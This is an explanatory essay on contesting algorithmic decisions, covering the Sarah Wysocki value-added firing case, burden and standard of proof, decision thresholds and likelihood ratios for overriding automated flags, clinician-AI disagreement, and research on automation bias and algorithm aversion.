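# Disputing an algorithm: the burden of proof on people who disagree, and deference to automated advice

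## What it means to dispute an automated output

Hospitals, courts, welfare offices, employers and schools use computer systems to score people and recommend what to do about them. A system may estimate a patient's risk of sepsis or a defendant's chance of rearrest. The professional who has to act on the output, or the person it describes, may disagree with it. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the output or the objection, and how much proof each side needs. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and critic of such systems, complained in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) that people hurt by harmful algorithms are "held to a far higher standard of evidence than the algorithms themselves."

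The systems can be simple. In SuperDataScience's 2026 podcast interview *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*, O'Neil said that a flow chart or a linear regression can cause the harm. On this view, a system is dangerous because its workings are secret, nobody in particular answers for its mistakes, and people have no choice about using it.

### The case of Sarah Wysocki

O'Neil's opening example is Sarah Wysocki, who taught fifth grade at MacFarland Middle School in Washington, D.C. In 2009 the district introduced IMPACT, a system for rating teachers. Officials wanted a measure that did not depend wholly on principals' opinions, since an administrator can be friends with a terrible teacher. At the end of the 2010–11 school year, the district dismissed Wysocki and 205 other teachers. Her reviews had been excellent, and according to the Education Writers Association's *One Teacher Feels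 Impact of 'Value-Added' Evaluations*, her assistant principal had urged her to share her techniques with other teachers. The district dismissed her because of her "value-added" score, which made up half of her rating.

A value-added score is meant to isolate how much a teacher contributed to students' test results. The district hired a consultancy, Mathematica Policy Research, to calculate it. *Measuring School and Teacher Value Added in DC, 2011-2012 School Year* (Isenberg and Hock, 2012) describes Mathematica's method, which had not changed in substance since the year Wysocki was dismissed. The statisticians predict what each student would have scored with the average teacher in the city, using the student's math and reading scores from the year before, along with poverty, disability, English proficiency and attendance. Then they compare the class's actual average with the predicted one.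 If a class is predicted to score 5 points above the city average, its teacher is average if the class scores exactly that and below average if it scores lower.

The result therefore depends heavily on last year's test. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model predicts each student will score the same as the year before. A child whose real level is 50 arrives with a 65 because somebody changed wrong answers on the answer sheet. With an average teacher, the child scores 50 this year, and the calculation shows a loss of 15 points. If half the class arrived with scores inflated by the same amount, the class average comes out 7.5 points below the prediction, even though there was nothing wrong with the teaching.

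Wysocki was convinced that this had happened to her. Many of her students came from Barnard Elementary School, where 29 percent had tested at an advanced reading level, five times the district average. But when classes started, many of them struggled with simple sentences. The Washington Post and USA Today later found high numbers of erasures on the tests at 41 schools, including Barnard, and heavy erasing suggests that an adult corrected the answers. Teachers had a motive, since poor results put their jobs at risk and good ones could bring a bonus of up to $8,000. Loewus (2012), in *When Value-Added Scores Don't Make Sense*, relayed the Post's report that more than half of Wysocki's students came from a school still under investigation. Loewus (2011) had already asked, as news of the dismissals spread, whether the district had used scores from schools under investigation to evaluate teachers.

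Wysocki appealed, Loewus reports, but the district upheld the firing. O'Neil therefore overstates it a little when she writes that nobody can appeal to a system like this one. Jason Kamras, the official who created IMPACT, told the Post that the erasures were "suggestive" and that the numbers for her class might have been wrong. But the evidence was not conclusive, and he thought the district had treated her fairly. He called gaps like the one between her classroom observations and her score "quite rare" and said this one did not necessarily mean that anything had gone wrong.

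Teachers dismissed under IMPACT, the D.C. school district's teacher evaluation system, had limited room to appeal. According to *Dismissal*, a policy review by the National Council on Teacher Quality, a dismissed D.C. teacher gets one appeal and has ten days to file it. In one IMPACT dismissal case before the District's Office of Employee Appeals, the district argued that a teacher may only challenge whether it had administered the evaluation properly. If that is right, a teacher might win by showing that the statisticians had used the wrong class list, but would find it much harder to win by showing that a correctly calculated score was a poor measure of their teaching. Some disputes did succeed. According to a report carried by the National Education Policy Center, an arbitrator ruled for a teacher fired under IMPACT, with perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars in back pay at stake, while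 others fired years earlier were still waiting for their cases to settle.

The district had decent grounds for trusting value-added scores in general, but rather weak grounds for trusting this one. Isenberg and Hock cite an experiment in Los Angeles in which schools assigned classes to teachers at random, and the teachers' earlier value-added scores helped predict how much those classes learned. The experiment covered only schools whose principals agreed to it, so the result may not hold everywhere. Mathematica also reported a margin of error for each teacher, gave no score to anyone with fewer than 15 students, and adjusted imprecise estimates towards the average. It corrected for chance variation in the previous year's test scores too, but that correction relies on the test's published reliability, so it would not remove the effect of adults altering answer sheets.

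### Burden and standard of proof

In legal terms, the district placed the burden of proof on Wysocki. Whoever carries that burden must produce evidence and persuade, or lose the dispute. Suppose a shop charges a customer twice. The customer carries the burden if the manager tells them to come back with a bank statement, and the shop carries it if it has to check its own till before keeping the money. The burden matters most when evidence is scarce, because whoever carries it loses if nobody can find the statement or the till roll.

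The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before anyone accepts a claim. A grey sky is enough evidence to take an umbrella, but not nearly enough to cancel a wedding. In court, a civil claim usually succeeds if it is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the same evidence can win damages but fail to convict.

Wysocki carried the burden of proof, and Kamras's answer set the standard of proof close to certainty. Nobody had to show that the fourth-grade results behind her score were sound before she lost her job over it, even though suspicions about those results were public. This is the imbalance O'Neil has in mind. But the burden and the standard are separate choices. The district could have left it to Wysocki to produce the evidence and asked only whether the score was more likely wrong than right, and she might well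 have won under that standard.

### Who is disputing

Kamras and Wysocki had different roles in relation to the same number. Kamras, a district official, was the operator, the person who receives an automated output and can act on it or against it, as a doctor or judge might. Wysocki was the affected person, the one the output is about.

Operators usually see the case as well as the output. A doctor can examine the patient and may learn something that never reached the system. Operators also see many cases, so they may notice where a system tends to fail. But they often can't see how it arrived at its answer. In *Alien Algorithms*, O'Neil (2016) describes a New York City principal who asked the city's education department about her teachers' scores and was told "you wouldn't understand it, it's math." O'Neil also told the Los Angeles Times (2016) that nobody in the city had access to the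 formula behind its teacher scores, and that the department could not explain them.

An operator who disagrees with the system can override it by making a decision that differs from its recommendation. The operator then takes mostly professional risks, which are losing time, trying a supervisor's patience, and being blamed if the override turns out badly.

An affected person can't override the output and can only try to persuade someone with authority to change the decision. Wysocki could ask for an explanation, submit evidence and appeal. People in her position often learn of the output only after it has counted against them, and they may lose a job, a benefit or their liberty long before anyone hears their appeal.

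People who dispute an automated output know their own case, but they see only that one. Wysocki could tell that her students did not read as well as their scores implied, which no statistician at Mathematica was in a position to notice. But she could not recalculate the prediction for her class, since it drew on results from across the city, and she could not easily find out whether other teachers had equally odd scores. The SuperDataScience notes to the 2026 interview describe algorithmic harm as statistical, and a single person is badly placed to observe a statistic. Asking for details did not help much either. Sarah Bax, a Washington math teacher, pressed Kamras for months, and he finally told her to wait for a technical report.

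The two disputes are connected, because an affected person's best hope is often an operator who is willing to override the output. The people who had watched Wysocki teach gave her good evaluations, but these could not outweigh the formula. Still, evidence about one dispute doesn't automatically apply to the other. If doctors overrule correct alerts too often, that may be a reason to make doctors justify themselves, but it is hardly a reason to make a benefits claimant prove that a computer-generated debt is wrong.

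### Ways of being wrong

Acting on a wrong output is a commission error, and missing a problem because the system did not flag it is an omission error. Ujifusa (2014), in *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores*, reported that Mathematica had miscalculated the 2012–13 scores of 44 out of 440 teachers in Washington, half of them too low and half too high. The district made a commission error when it fired one teacher as a result, and it then tried to reinstate that teacher. The scores that were too high could lead to omission errors, because a principal who sees a good score may not check on a class that is in trouble. Automation bias, the tendency to give automated output more weight than its reliability warrants, makes both errors more likely. Operators can also make a mistake by overriding an output that was right.

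How often a system errs depends on which errors one counts. In *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms*, O'Neil describes an agency that receives reports of child abuse, cannot send a caseworker to every family, and wants a system to pick out the serious calls. A false positive is a family flagged where there is no abuse, which could lead the agency to take the child away. A false negative leaves an abused child without a visit. Sensitivity is the share of real abuse cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag.

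Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from whether abuse really occurred, which nobody knows when a call comes in. A parent who has been flagged wants to know how often flags are right. This is the positive predictive value, and it can be low even when the other two figures are high. Imagine 1,000 calls, of which 50 involve real abuse, and a system that flags 80 percent of the real cases (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of the harmless ones (its specificity). It correctly flags 40 families and wrongly flags 95, so only about 30 percent of its flags are right. The vendor could still truthfully advertise 90 percent specificity. If 500 of the 1,000 calls involved real abuse, the same system would make 400 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, and about 89 percent of its flags would be right.

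Nobody could calculate these figures for the Washington teachers, because there was no independent list of who the bad teachers were. O'Neil stresses that the district fired the people with low scores, and their departure then looked like proof that the scores worked. She also writes as if the algorithm picked out all 206 dismissed teachers, which is doubtful. By Loewus's account, only 12 percent of the district's teachers received value-added scores, so other parts of the rating probably accounted for many of the dismissals.

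Consistency is easier to check than accuracy. Some New York teachers received two scores in one year because they taught two grades, and O'Neil reports that for one in four of them the scores were more than 40 points apart on a 100-point scale. Washington's school district, DCPS, cut the weight of its own scores from 50 to 35 percent for 2012–13. After a 2022 review, it announced changes that lowered the weight to 25 percent, partly because many teachers found the scores stressful.

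### Is O'Neil right?

O'Neil generalises from a selected set of cases. Collins (2017), in *Cathy O'Neil's Weapons of Math Destruction*, notes that O'Neil picks out her target systems by their opacity, unfairness and scale. People affected by systems chosen for being opaque and unfair are likely to struggle to get a fair hearing. There are other examples, including the Post Office Horizon case in Britain, where courts convicted branch managers on the records of faulty accounting software. But collecting bad cases doesn't show how common they are.

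Even the Wysocki case is uncertain. O'Neil says only that it is "conceivable" that Wysocki's students arrived with inflated scores. The evidence seems to favour Wysocki, and a school in northern Virginia hired her within days, but nobody established what those students would have scored on an honest test.

There is also no comparison with how a teacher would have fared trying to overturn a principal's low opinion of her. Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a think tank, replied to O'Neil that she went too far and that human judgement also has serious failings, such as judges letting football games affect their decisions. O'Neil concedes part of this, acknowledging that under the old system a principal could fire a teacher on a whim. If people also need ironclad evidence to overturn a boss's opinion, the imbalance is between institutions and individuals, and software is only the latest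 example. O'Neil may partly agree, since according to the SuperDataScience notes she calls her job auditing bureaucracies rather than algorithms.

One question is whether people who disagree with automated systems are held to a higher standard than the systems are in ordinary hospitals, offices and courts. The answer may differ between the people who operate the systems and the people affected by them.

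The other question is whether the higher standard, where it exists, is a mistake. Sometimes it is justified. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a vague doubt should rarely be enough to overturn its output, just as people don't redo a calculator's long division because the answer looks odd. But Wysocki's complaint was that somebody had used bad data for this particular score, not that value-added scores are usually wrong. A good general record does little to answer that complaint.

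## How much evidence an override should need

How sure an operator should be before overriding a system depends on how often the system is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* recounts a medical formula for this, which Pauker and Kassirer published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1975. They were working out when to treat a patient who might be ill, but the same reasoning applies to any decision about whether to act on a warning.

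### The threshold for acting

*How do physicians decide to treat* uses the example of a doctor who has to estimate the chance that a patient with a sore throat has a streptococcal infection. She should prescribe an antibiotic if infection is very likely, but not if it is very unlikely. The treatment threshold is the probability in between at which the two choices are equally good.

Let p be the probability that the patient is ill. Withholding treatment risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the harm done by a false negative. Treating risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Treatment is the better bet when the first cost is larger than the second, which works out as:

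p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The formula in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* is 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who isn't. This is equivalent, because an ill patient who goes untreated loses the benefit of the treatment.

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for treatment is 1/20, or 5 percent, so the doctor should treat many patients who are probably healthy. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* compares software that screens for opioid misuse at thresholds from 5 to 50 percent. That range covers anyone who thinks a missed case is between 1 and 19 times as bad as a needless intervention.

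Legal standards of proof fit the formula too. "More likely than not" makes sense if mistakes in favour of either side are equally bad. A court that thinks convicting an innocent person is 19 times worse than acquitting a guilty one should require a probability of 95 percent. Likewise, a school district that reinstates a teacher only when it is 95 percent sure her score was wrong treats a mistaken reinstatement as 19 times worse than a mistaken dismissal. A standard close to certainty, like the one Sarah Wysocki faced, implies something like that ratio, which few officials would defend openly.

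Somebody still has to judge how bad each kind of error would be. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) criticises the original model for leaving out the decision-maker's values and preferences. A patient who dreads a drug's side effects may reasonably want a higher threshold than her doctor does.

### Weighing an objection against a flag

A hypothetical system screens 10,000 patients for a disease that 1 percent of them have. Its sensitivity is 90 percent, so it flags 90 of the 100 ill patients. Its specificity is 95 percent, so it also flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Of its 585 flags, 90 are right, or 15.4 percent. The odds that a flagged patient is ill are therefore 90 to 495, or 2 to 11.

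Suppose a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A flagged patient's risk of 15.4 percent is well above the 5 percent threshold, so without further evidence the operator should act on the flag, even though it is probably wrong. If a clinician examines the patient and finds nothing, that finding justifies an override only if it lowers the odds from 2:11 to below 1:19, the equivalent of 5 percent.

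A likelihood ratio measures how far her evidence moves the odds. She divides the probability of her finding if the patient is ill by its probability if the patient is healthy, then multiplies the old odds by the result. A ratio of 1 changes nothing. She needs a ratio below (1/19) ÷ (2/11), or about 0.29, so her finding must be more than about three and a half times as likely in a healthy patient as in an ill one.

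Suppose she recognises 80 percent of ill patients and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy ones, and her errors are independent of the system's. When she judges a flagged patient healthy, the likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.90, or 0.22, which is low enough to justify overriding the flag. Of the flagged patients, she would wrongly clear 18 of the 90 who are ill and rightly clear about 446 of the 495 who are healthy, so a flagged patient she clears has a 3.9 percent chance of being ill.

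The clinician is less accurate than the system on both measures, but her overrides still do more good than harm. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 19, acting on every flag causes 495 units of harm. Letting her override causes about 392, including the harm from the 18 ill patients she misses. Both totals exclude the ten ill patients whom the system never flagged. Operators should therefore not have to be more accurate than the system before they may overrule it.

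If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent and the burden of proof moves to whoever wants to act on the flag. A 15.4 percent chance of illness is too low, so the flag needs support from evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 5.5. The clinician's agreement would be enough, because her judgment that a patient is ill has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.10, or 8, which raises the probability to 59 percent.

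Prevalence matters as much as the consequences of an error. In a clinic where 10 percent of patients have the disease, two-thirds of the same system's flags are correct.

| Patients who are ill | Harm of a miss, in false alarms | Flags that are right | Threshold | Likelihood ratio an override needs | Is the clinician's 0.22 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 15.4% | 5% | Below 0.29 | Yes |
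| 1% | 1 | 15.4% | 50% | None: acting on the flag needs 5.5 | Not needed |
| 10% | 19 | 66.7% | 5% | Below 0.026 | No |
| 10% | 1 | 66.7% | 50% | Below 0.5 | Yes |

Overriding an all-clear can require far more evidence than overriding a flag. At 1 percent prevalence, the system gives an all-clear to 9,415 patients, of whom only 10 are ill. Even if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a clinician needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 49.5 to justify treating one of these patients, and her own judgement has a ratio of only 8. A hospital that requires the same paperwork for every override will therefore ask too much of some clinicians and too little of others.

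The calculation doesn't depend on which party is the machine. The flag multiplies the odds of illness by 18 and the clinician's finding divides them by 4.5, in either order. If a human specialist had flagged the patient and a computer's result had contradicted the flag, with the same accuracies, the answer would be the same. The burden of proof should depend on the base rate, the accuracy of each side and how bad each kind of error would be. A rule that always puts the burden on the human ignores all three.

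### When both make the same mistakes

The figure of 0.22 assumed that the clinician and the system err independently. This means that among ill patients, and separately among healthy ones, knowing the system's answer doesn't help predict the clinician's. According to *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, repeating even a weak test eventually gives an accurate diagnosis if this assumption holds, but this is not guaranteed if it fails. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* treats independence as reasonable only if the tests rest on different biology, such as inspecting tissue and running a PCR test, which detects genetic material. By that standard, a clinician who examines the patient has some evidence of her own, while one who rereads the scan the system analysed may have very little.

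*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests agree more often than chance would produce, the second is more sensitive among patients who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those who tested negative. Suppose that the smudges on a scan that cause the system to err often cause the clinician to err too. Overall, she still recognises 80 percent of ill patients and clears 90 percent of healthy ones, but among flagged patients she recognises 85 percent of the ill and clears only 40 percent of the healthy. When she judges a flagged patient healthy, the likelihood ratio is therefore 0.15/0.40, or about 0.38. The patient's risk falls only to 6.4 percent, which is still above the 5 percent threshold, so she should not override the flag.

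Her agreement loses even more of its value. Its ratio falls from 8 to 1.4 (0.85/0.60), so a patient whom she and the software both classify as ill has about a 20 percent chance of being ill, compared with 59 percent if their judgements were independent. Statisticians allow for this by adding a covariance term to the product of the two sensitivities. If the judgements were independent, she and the software would both detect the illness in 72 percent of ill patients (0.90 × 0.80). In this example they both detect it in 76.5 percent, so the covariance is 0.045. A hospital can't calculate the covariance from separate accuracy figures for its doctors and its software. It has to check how accurately the doctors judge patients whom the software has flagged.

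An operator may also have information that the system lacked. In an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but the operator knows that the person has just broken a leg. Such evidence can have a likelihood ratio close to zero, in which case the operator should override even a very accurate system.

### When the accuracy figures come from elsewhere

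A system's published accuracy describes how well it worked for the people it was tested on. Dosing formulas for warfarin, a blood thinner, were developed mostly from studies of patients of white European ancestry, and tend to set doses too low for black patients.

Suppose the 95 percent specificity in the worked example came from a research hospital, and at a local clinic it is 85 percent. The system now wrongly flags 1,485 healthy patients, and only 5.7 percent of its flags are right. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the clinician can justify an override with little more than a hunch, since a likelihood ratio of 0.87 is enough. If the specificity is 80 percent, a flagged patient has only a 4.3 percent chance of being ill, and a flag alone does not justify acting.

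The clinic often won't know which figure applies. If it considers 95 and 85 percent equally likely, it should treat a flag as having an 8.3 percent chance of being right, and an override then needs a ratio below 0.58. Not knowing the local accuracy therefore generally makes an override easier to justify here, because the average includes the possibility that the system is less accurate than advertised. The clinic can improve its estimate by recording how many flags prove correct, provided that it checks them independently of the system.

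### Whether a group rate can prove anything about one person

A person who is scored may reject this reasoning. If 70 percent of people with a defendant's score reoffend, the defendant can reply that this is a fact about other people. Lawyers and philosophers discuss this as the problem of naked statistical evidence, meaning a group rate with no evidence specific to the individual.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, begin with two cases in which a bus causes harm. In the first, a witness who is right about 70 percent of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus, and a court will rely on that testimony. In the second, there is no witness, but the company owns 70 percent of the buses in the area. Courts typically refuse to find against the company on that evidence, although the probability of error is the same.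 Enoch and Fisher (2015), in *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, note that courts often won't even admit such statistics as evidence.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson used a more extreme case, described in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Thomson, ‘Liability and Individualized Evidence’*. Two men shoot at Summers and a pellet hits him. There is a 95 percent chance that it came from Tice's gun, but only because Tice fired most of the pellets. Tice is guilty of attempted murder either way. Convicting him of murder on the proportion alone seems wrong, and would still seem wrong if the proportion were higher. Thomson's explanation was that if a witness saw the bus, the fact that it belonged to Blue Bus helped cause the testimony, whereas the company's market share has no such causal connection with the accident.

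Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If you hold a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, you don't know from the odds alone that it has lost. You do know if you read the winning numbers in a newspaper, even if the chance of a misprint means you are no more likely to be right. Had your ticket won, the newspaper would probably have printed your numbers and you would have changed your mind, but the odds of the lottery would have been the same.

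They don't think courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake, though. They argue that courts should distrust statistics because of the effect on incentives. If a court punishes people based on a group rate, a member of the group gains nothing by behaving well, since the rate will count against him anyway.

There are good replies. Enoch and colleagues concede that testimony is statistical too, since about 30 percent of the witness's identifications are wrong. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that reasons for belief unrelated to accuracy do not straightforwardly show that statistics are insufficient for legal responsibility. Legal practice also varies more than the examples suggest. In Kaminsky v. Hertz (Michigan, 1980), a court held Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo because Hertz owned 90 percent of such trucks.

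The critics seem right that a group rate is evidence about each member. Denying this would be odd in medicine, where doctors act on 5 percent risks and nobody feels wronged. Enoch and colleagues agree that a deli's bad record is a good reason to avoid its sandwiches. But the incentive argument has force when the consequence is a punishment, and then it matters what went into the output. A diagnostic scan would usually look different if the patient were healthy, so a flag based on it resembles the newspaper example. A rearrest score based on age, neighbourhood and past arrests would be the same whatever the defendant was going to do next, so it is more like the market share example. Courts have separate rules about whether to admit a computer's output.

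Wysocki's score came from her own students' results, so it was not a naked statistic. But if she was right about the earlier tests, a belief, based on the score, that she taught badly was not sensitive in Enoch and colleagues' sense.

### When a doctor and a machine disagree

*The Deception of Certainty* (Funer, 2022) quotes a 2020 passage in which Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens imagine a doctor who is 80 percent confident that a patient has one skin disease, while an algorithm assigns about the same confidence to another. They ask whether she should wake her superior for another opinion. If both confidence figures were accurate, she could combine them as above. But neural networks are often overconfident, people's stated confidence is rarely a true probability, and the algorithm usually can't explain its output.

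Philosophers who study disagreement between equals offer two main answers. On the equal-weight view, the doctor should become less confident when an equally competent party disagrees, and on the steadfast view she may keep her opinion. Grote and Berens declined to choose between these views, though they thought that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice", especially for a novice, since the algorithm has probably learned from several experts. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, class Grote and Berens as advocates of deference. This overstates their commitment, because they also held that nobody could yet assess an opaque algorithm well enough to justify deferring to it.

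Averaging a clinician's estimate with an algorithm's can lead to the wrong decision. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes one way to average them, by adding the two sets of probabilities and rescaling the result. In the worked example, the clinician who judges a patient healthy would on her own put the risk at 0.2 percent, while the risk based on the system's flag alone is 15.4 percent. The average, 7.8 percent, is high enough to justify treatment. But the two judgements were independent, and combining them properly gave 3.9 percent, which is too low. Averaging is better suited to two opinions about the same evidence than to two separate pieces of evidence.

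Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, think the real difficulty is responsibility. A doctor who disagrees with a colleague has to justify her decision, but the two can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they see that they need more tests. A diagnostic system doesn't respond to reasons, and the doctor isn't allowed to ignore its output, so the burden of proof shifts to her. They propose a "rule of disagreement": if the system contradicts the doctor's initial diagnosis, she must get a second opinion from another physician, and if it agrees, she doesn't have to do anything more. They compare the system to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and then dies before explaining it. They argue that we wouldn't let the doctor simply adopt the dead colleague's view, because he can no longer answer for it.

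Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. Two parties can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, so a doctor who treats the system's output as confirmation should be able to explain why it is. If so, the rule should require a second physician in every case, and the system would save no time.

The worked example suggests that each side can be right, depending on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose that the second physician is exactly as accurate as the first, and that all three judgements are independent. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a second opinion can change the decision only when the first doctor and the system disagree, as Kempt and Nagel's rule assumes. They would disagree about 1,410 or so of the 10,000 patients. If the two mistakes are equally bad,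 a second opinion can change the decision only when the doctor and the system agree that the patient is ill, because a dissenting physician would then lower the probability of illness from 59 percent to 24 percent. When they disagree, that probability stays below 50 percent even if the second physician sides with whoever suspects illness. Correlated errors further strengthen Jongsma and Sand's case, because they make agreement less informative.

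The rule also faces practical objections. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* warns that second opinions use up resources and may introduce subjectivity of their own. Kempt and Nagel allow an exception for places without enough doctors. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they also worry that a physician might game the rule by looking at the system's answer first and then working backwards to a matching diagnosis. That would remove the disagreement, along with any independent evidence she had. They suggest software that gives its answer only after she has committed to her own.

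Checking for errors can settle some conflicts between a doctor and a system without any need to weigh their opinions. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, give the examples of a doctor who copies down a patient's cancer history wrongly and a system that misreads an image and reports late-stage cancer in a patient with no symptoms. They reserve the word "disagreement" for cases in which both sides have reasonable support, such as a possible early tumour that the system detects and the doctor doesn't.

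Funer regards such cases as a stalemate between the doctor's reasons and the system's accuracy, and wants systems to be more interpretable when decisions are more serious. The ethicist Alex John London, whom Funer is answering, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for years without knowing how it worked. London seems right about probabilities, since a well-tested record is evidence even if nobody can explain it. The system's reasons matter more when the doctor needs to know whether that record applies to this patient, or whether the system has already taken account of what the doctor has noticed.

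A doctor may also accept a system's probabilities but weigh the harms differently. Pozzi and colleagues describe a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who has had bad experiences with the drugs and is afraid of bleeding again. Consulting a second physician could take precious time and produce a third recommendation. The patient's fear of bleeding is a reason to raise the threshold for treatment, and the doctor can act on that reason without proving the software wrong about the clot.

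## How automation bias works

The calculations above assume that an operator judges a case herself before combining her judgement with the system's output. At work she often sees the output first, and it can change which evidence she looks at and how she interprets it.

### From the output to the decision

A caseworker in a benefits office might open a claim that software has flagged as likely fraud. The file holds bank statements, a letter from the claimant's employer and notes of a phone call. Without the flag, she would have to read all of it to form a view. The flag gives her a possible answer before she starts, so she looks for whatever might explain the flag, perhaps two large deposits, and skims the rest.

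Fingerprint examiners' attention shifts in the same way. They search a database for prints resembling one from a crime scene, and the software ranks the candidates by similarity. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly shuffled the ranking. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top, even though its position no longer reflected similarity.

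People also give less weight to evidence that contradicts the software. Suppose the employer's letter explains the deposits as back pay. A caseworker who read the letter first might have closed the file, but one who has seen the flag may suspect the letter is forged, or not read it at all. She could phone the employer, but that takes time, and the more reliable the software is, the less reason she has to check it. If each check takes ten minutes and 90 flags in 100 are right, she will spend an hour and forty minutes, on average, for every mistake she finds. If 99 in 100 are right, she will spend nearly 17 hours.

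By the time she decides, the flag has become an anchor, a starting point from which people tend to adjust too little. She should be asking whether the file contains enough evidence to accuse the claimant, but she asks whether it contains enough to clear him, which puts the burden of proof on him even though no rule requires it.

### Bias, complacency and justified trust

Psychologists distinguish automation bias from complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with an automated one for their attention. A nurse who is busy with one patient may stop glancing at another's monitor because it has an alarm. Automation bias concerns advice about a decision, and someone can study the advice carefully and still give it too much weight. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded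 that the two overlap, that attention is central to both, and that both affect experts as well as novices.

A person shows automation bias if she checks a system's advice less than its reliability and the harm of a mistake warrant. A caseworker who checks few flags from an excellent system will sometimes act on a wrong one, but her trust may still be justified. Experiments often can't apply this test cleanly, because the researchers plant the errors and the participants can't know how many to expect.

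### The flight simulator experiments

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias in aviation in the 1990s. Airlines were installing computers that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions, and the researchers suspected that computers meant to reduce human error would also cause new kinds of error.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's best-known experiment on automation bias appeared in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always accurate. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded about 59 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for students who had just the instruments.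 When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

The first result is convincing because people without the aid caught nearly all of the events. This suggests the events were easy to notice and that the aid itself stopped people looking. But the participants were students who were not responsible for any passengers.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots, who shut down an engine after a false fire warning even though other indicators showed that it was healthy. Many later remembered seeing signs of fire that had never appeared, so the warning may have affected what they thought they had checked. More experienced pilots were also more likely to miss problems that the automation had not reported.

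### Wrong answers from a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied ordinary reasoning with a chatbot, using questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

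In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. Those with access consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed correct answers 93 percent of the time and wrong ones 80 percent of the time.

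People working alone got 45.8 percent of the questions right. With the chatbot available, they got 71.0 percent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, and people who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They regard it as broader than automation bias because the user stops deliberating altogether. The fall in accuracy is good evidence that wrong answers misled people. But the 80 percent figure doesn't show that four in five users stopped thinking, because many people reach the same wrong answers unaided. Someone who thought the ball cost 10 cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having surrendered.

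People with access to the chatbot got about 51 percent of the questions right, averaged over its right and wrong answers, which was slightly more than people working alone. With the same habits, chatbot users would have gained from any assistant that was right more than about 36 percent of the time. They deferred too readily to wrong answers, but ignoring the chatbot would have made them worse off.

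Wharton Executive Education (2026) passes on to managers Shaw and Nave's larger claim that AI is now a third system of thought, as influential in decisions as intuition and deliberation. Seven puzzles can't establish this, and both researchers say that other kinds of reasoning, and settings outside the laboratory, still need testing.

### When people reject good advice

People also reject advice they should take. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this algorithm aversion. Their participants watched forecasts being made by a statistical model, a person, both or neither, then chose whose forecasts would determine their bonus. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person. This was because they lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

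In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that laypeople gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

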